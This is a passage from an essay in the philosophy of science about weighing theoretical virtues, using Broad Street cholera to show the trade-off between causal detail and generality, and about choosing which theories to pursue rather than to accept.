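| Simplicity listed twice, as "few entities" and "few principles", with the same mark for each | 29 | 23 | A |
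| Simplicity and unification averaged into one aesthetic mark | 13 | 13.5 | B |

The theories are the same in every row. The last row matters for the classifications of virtues because Keas puts simplicity and unification in one class, while Zukerman separates them. Neither proposes adding up marks, but anyone who gave each class equal weight would choose B using Keas's classes and A using Zukerman's.

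Majority Judgment has the same weakness. In another of Boyer-Kassem's examples, three scientists grade a theory on three criteria, and four of the nine grades are Good and five are Fair. If the scientists mean the same things by the criteria, the middle grades for the three criteria are Good, Good and Fair, so the theory is Good overall. If each scientist means something different, there are nine criteria, and the middle of the nine grades is Fair, so the theory is Fair overall.

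Dividing a virtue is harmless if we also divide its weight, for example by giving three names for unification a third of the weight each. This is easy when the names are exact synonyms but harder when virtues overlap only partly, like scope and unification, because we have to judge how much each one adds. One check is whether a theory could gain the second virtue without gaining any of the first. If it could not, the second deserves no weight of its own. Bayes' rule avoids the problem for evidence because the parts combine into the same likelihood however we divide the evidence.

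### Causal detail and generality

Some virtues tend to conflict by their nature. The more causal detail an explanation contains, the fewer cases it fits. In 1854 cholera killed more than 500 people around Broad Street in London within about ten days. Investigators traced the outbreak to a sick baby. The mother had rinsed the baby's nappies and emptied the water into a cesspool, which leaked into the well of a public pump. This explains the deaths around Broad Street, but it fits no other outbreak.

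We can leave out details to make the explanation more general:

| Explanation | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The baby, the cesspool and the pump | one outbreak | nothing important about that outbreak |
| People catch cholera from water that contains infected waste | most cholera outbreaks | why this one began in Broad Street |
| An infection spreads as long as each case causes more than one new case on average | outbreaks of any infectious disease | how the disease passes from person to person |

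A historian might want the first explanation, an engineer designing sewers the second, and a planner preparing for an unknown disease the third. Unlike the theories of Ptolemy and Copernicus, the three are compatible, so nobody has to choose which to believe. When detail and generality conflict, we often need to decide only which true explanation suits our purpose.

Sometimes we can have both more causal detail and wider coverage. Newton's formula for gravity improves on Galileo's law of free fall in both respects, but to use it we have to know the figures for each planet. Van der Waals's correction to the gas law similarly needs two extra numbers for each gas. The correction is useful when the gas is dense, but for a mole of carbon dioxide in 25 litres at 27 °C it changes the pressure by only about 0.4 per cent, and most people would use the simpler law.

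### Choosing what to work on

A scientist deciding what to work on does not need to settle which theory is true. Kuhn thought that scientists who take up a new paradigm rely more on its promise than on its achievements so far. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) develops this idea by treating the virtues as signs that a theory is worth pursuing. Unlike Kuhn, it makes no substantial claims about when to accept a theory. In one of its examples, physicists must choose among many proposed extensions of the Standard Model, the best current theory of matter, without conclusive evidence for any of them.

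*Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues that choosing which theories to pursue requires different criteria from choosing which to accept. Consistency and agreement with the evidence matter less for pursuit, so other features can matter more. For example, physicists had good reason to develop Bohr's model of the atom even though it conflicted with the accepted theory of electricity.

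Virtues that conflict when we ask what to believe can play different parts when we ask what to pursue. Scope affects how much we would gain if the theory were right. Refutability affects how quickly we can find out, and fit with accepted beliefs affects how probable success is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory is considering three ideas:

| Idea | Probability that it is right | Value if right | Years to test | Expected value per year |
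|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and narrow | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Unlikely but broad | 0.1 | 30 | 1 | 3 |
| Unlikely but quick to test | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 | 5 |

The laboratory should begin with an idea that is probably false. Someone who used the virtues only to judge probability would have chosen an idea more likely to be true.

Disagreement about how to weigh conflicting virtues can be an advantage. Kuhn argued that it spreads the risk of choosing a new theory. Suppose that theory A has a 0.6 probability of being true, its only rival B has 0.4, and each of ten teams has an independent 0.3 chance of proving its theory if that theory is true. If all ten teams work on A, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 58 per cent. If five work on each theory, it is about 83 per cent. Teams with identical priorities might all choose A unless they agreed to divide the work.

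Despite these arguments, the virtues may still be useful guides to belief. Nyrup raises the possibility that they give us reasons only to investigate a theory, but a feature that makes a theory worth testing might also make it more probable. Fit with accepted beliefs seems to do both.

*Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* objects that choosing which theory to pursue is a different question from choosing which to accept, and that scientists must eventually accept some theory if they are to build on it. Boyer-Kassem makes a related distinction between research funders, who can divide money between two theories without ranking them, and scientists, who usually have to work on one. The need to choose is often more pressing outside research. In the 1850s, a city with a cholera outbreak could pay for studies of both water and foul air, but it still had to decide whether to shut a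 suspected water pump.
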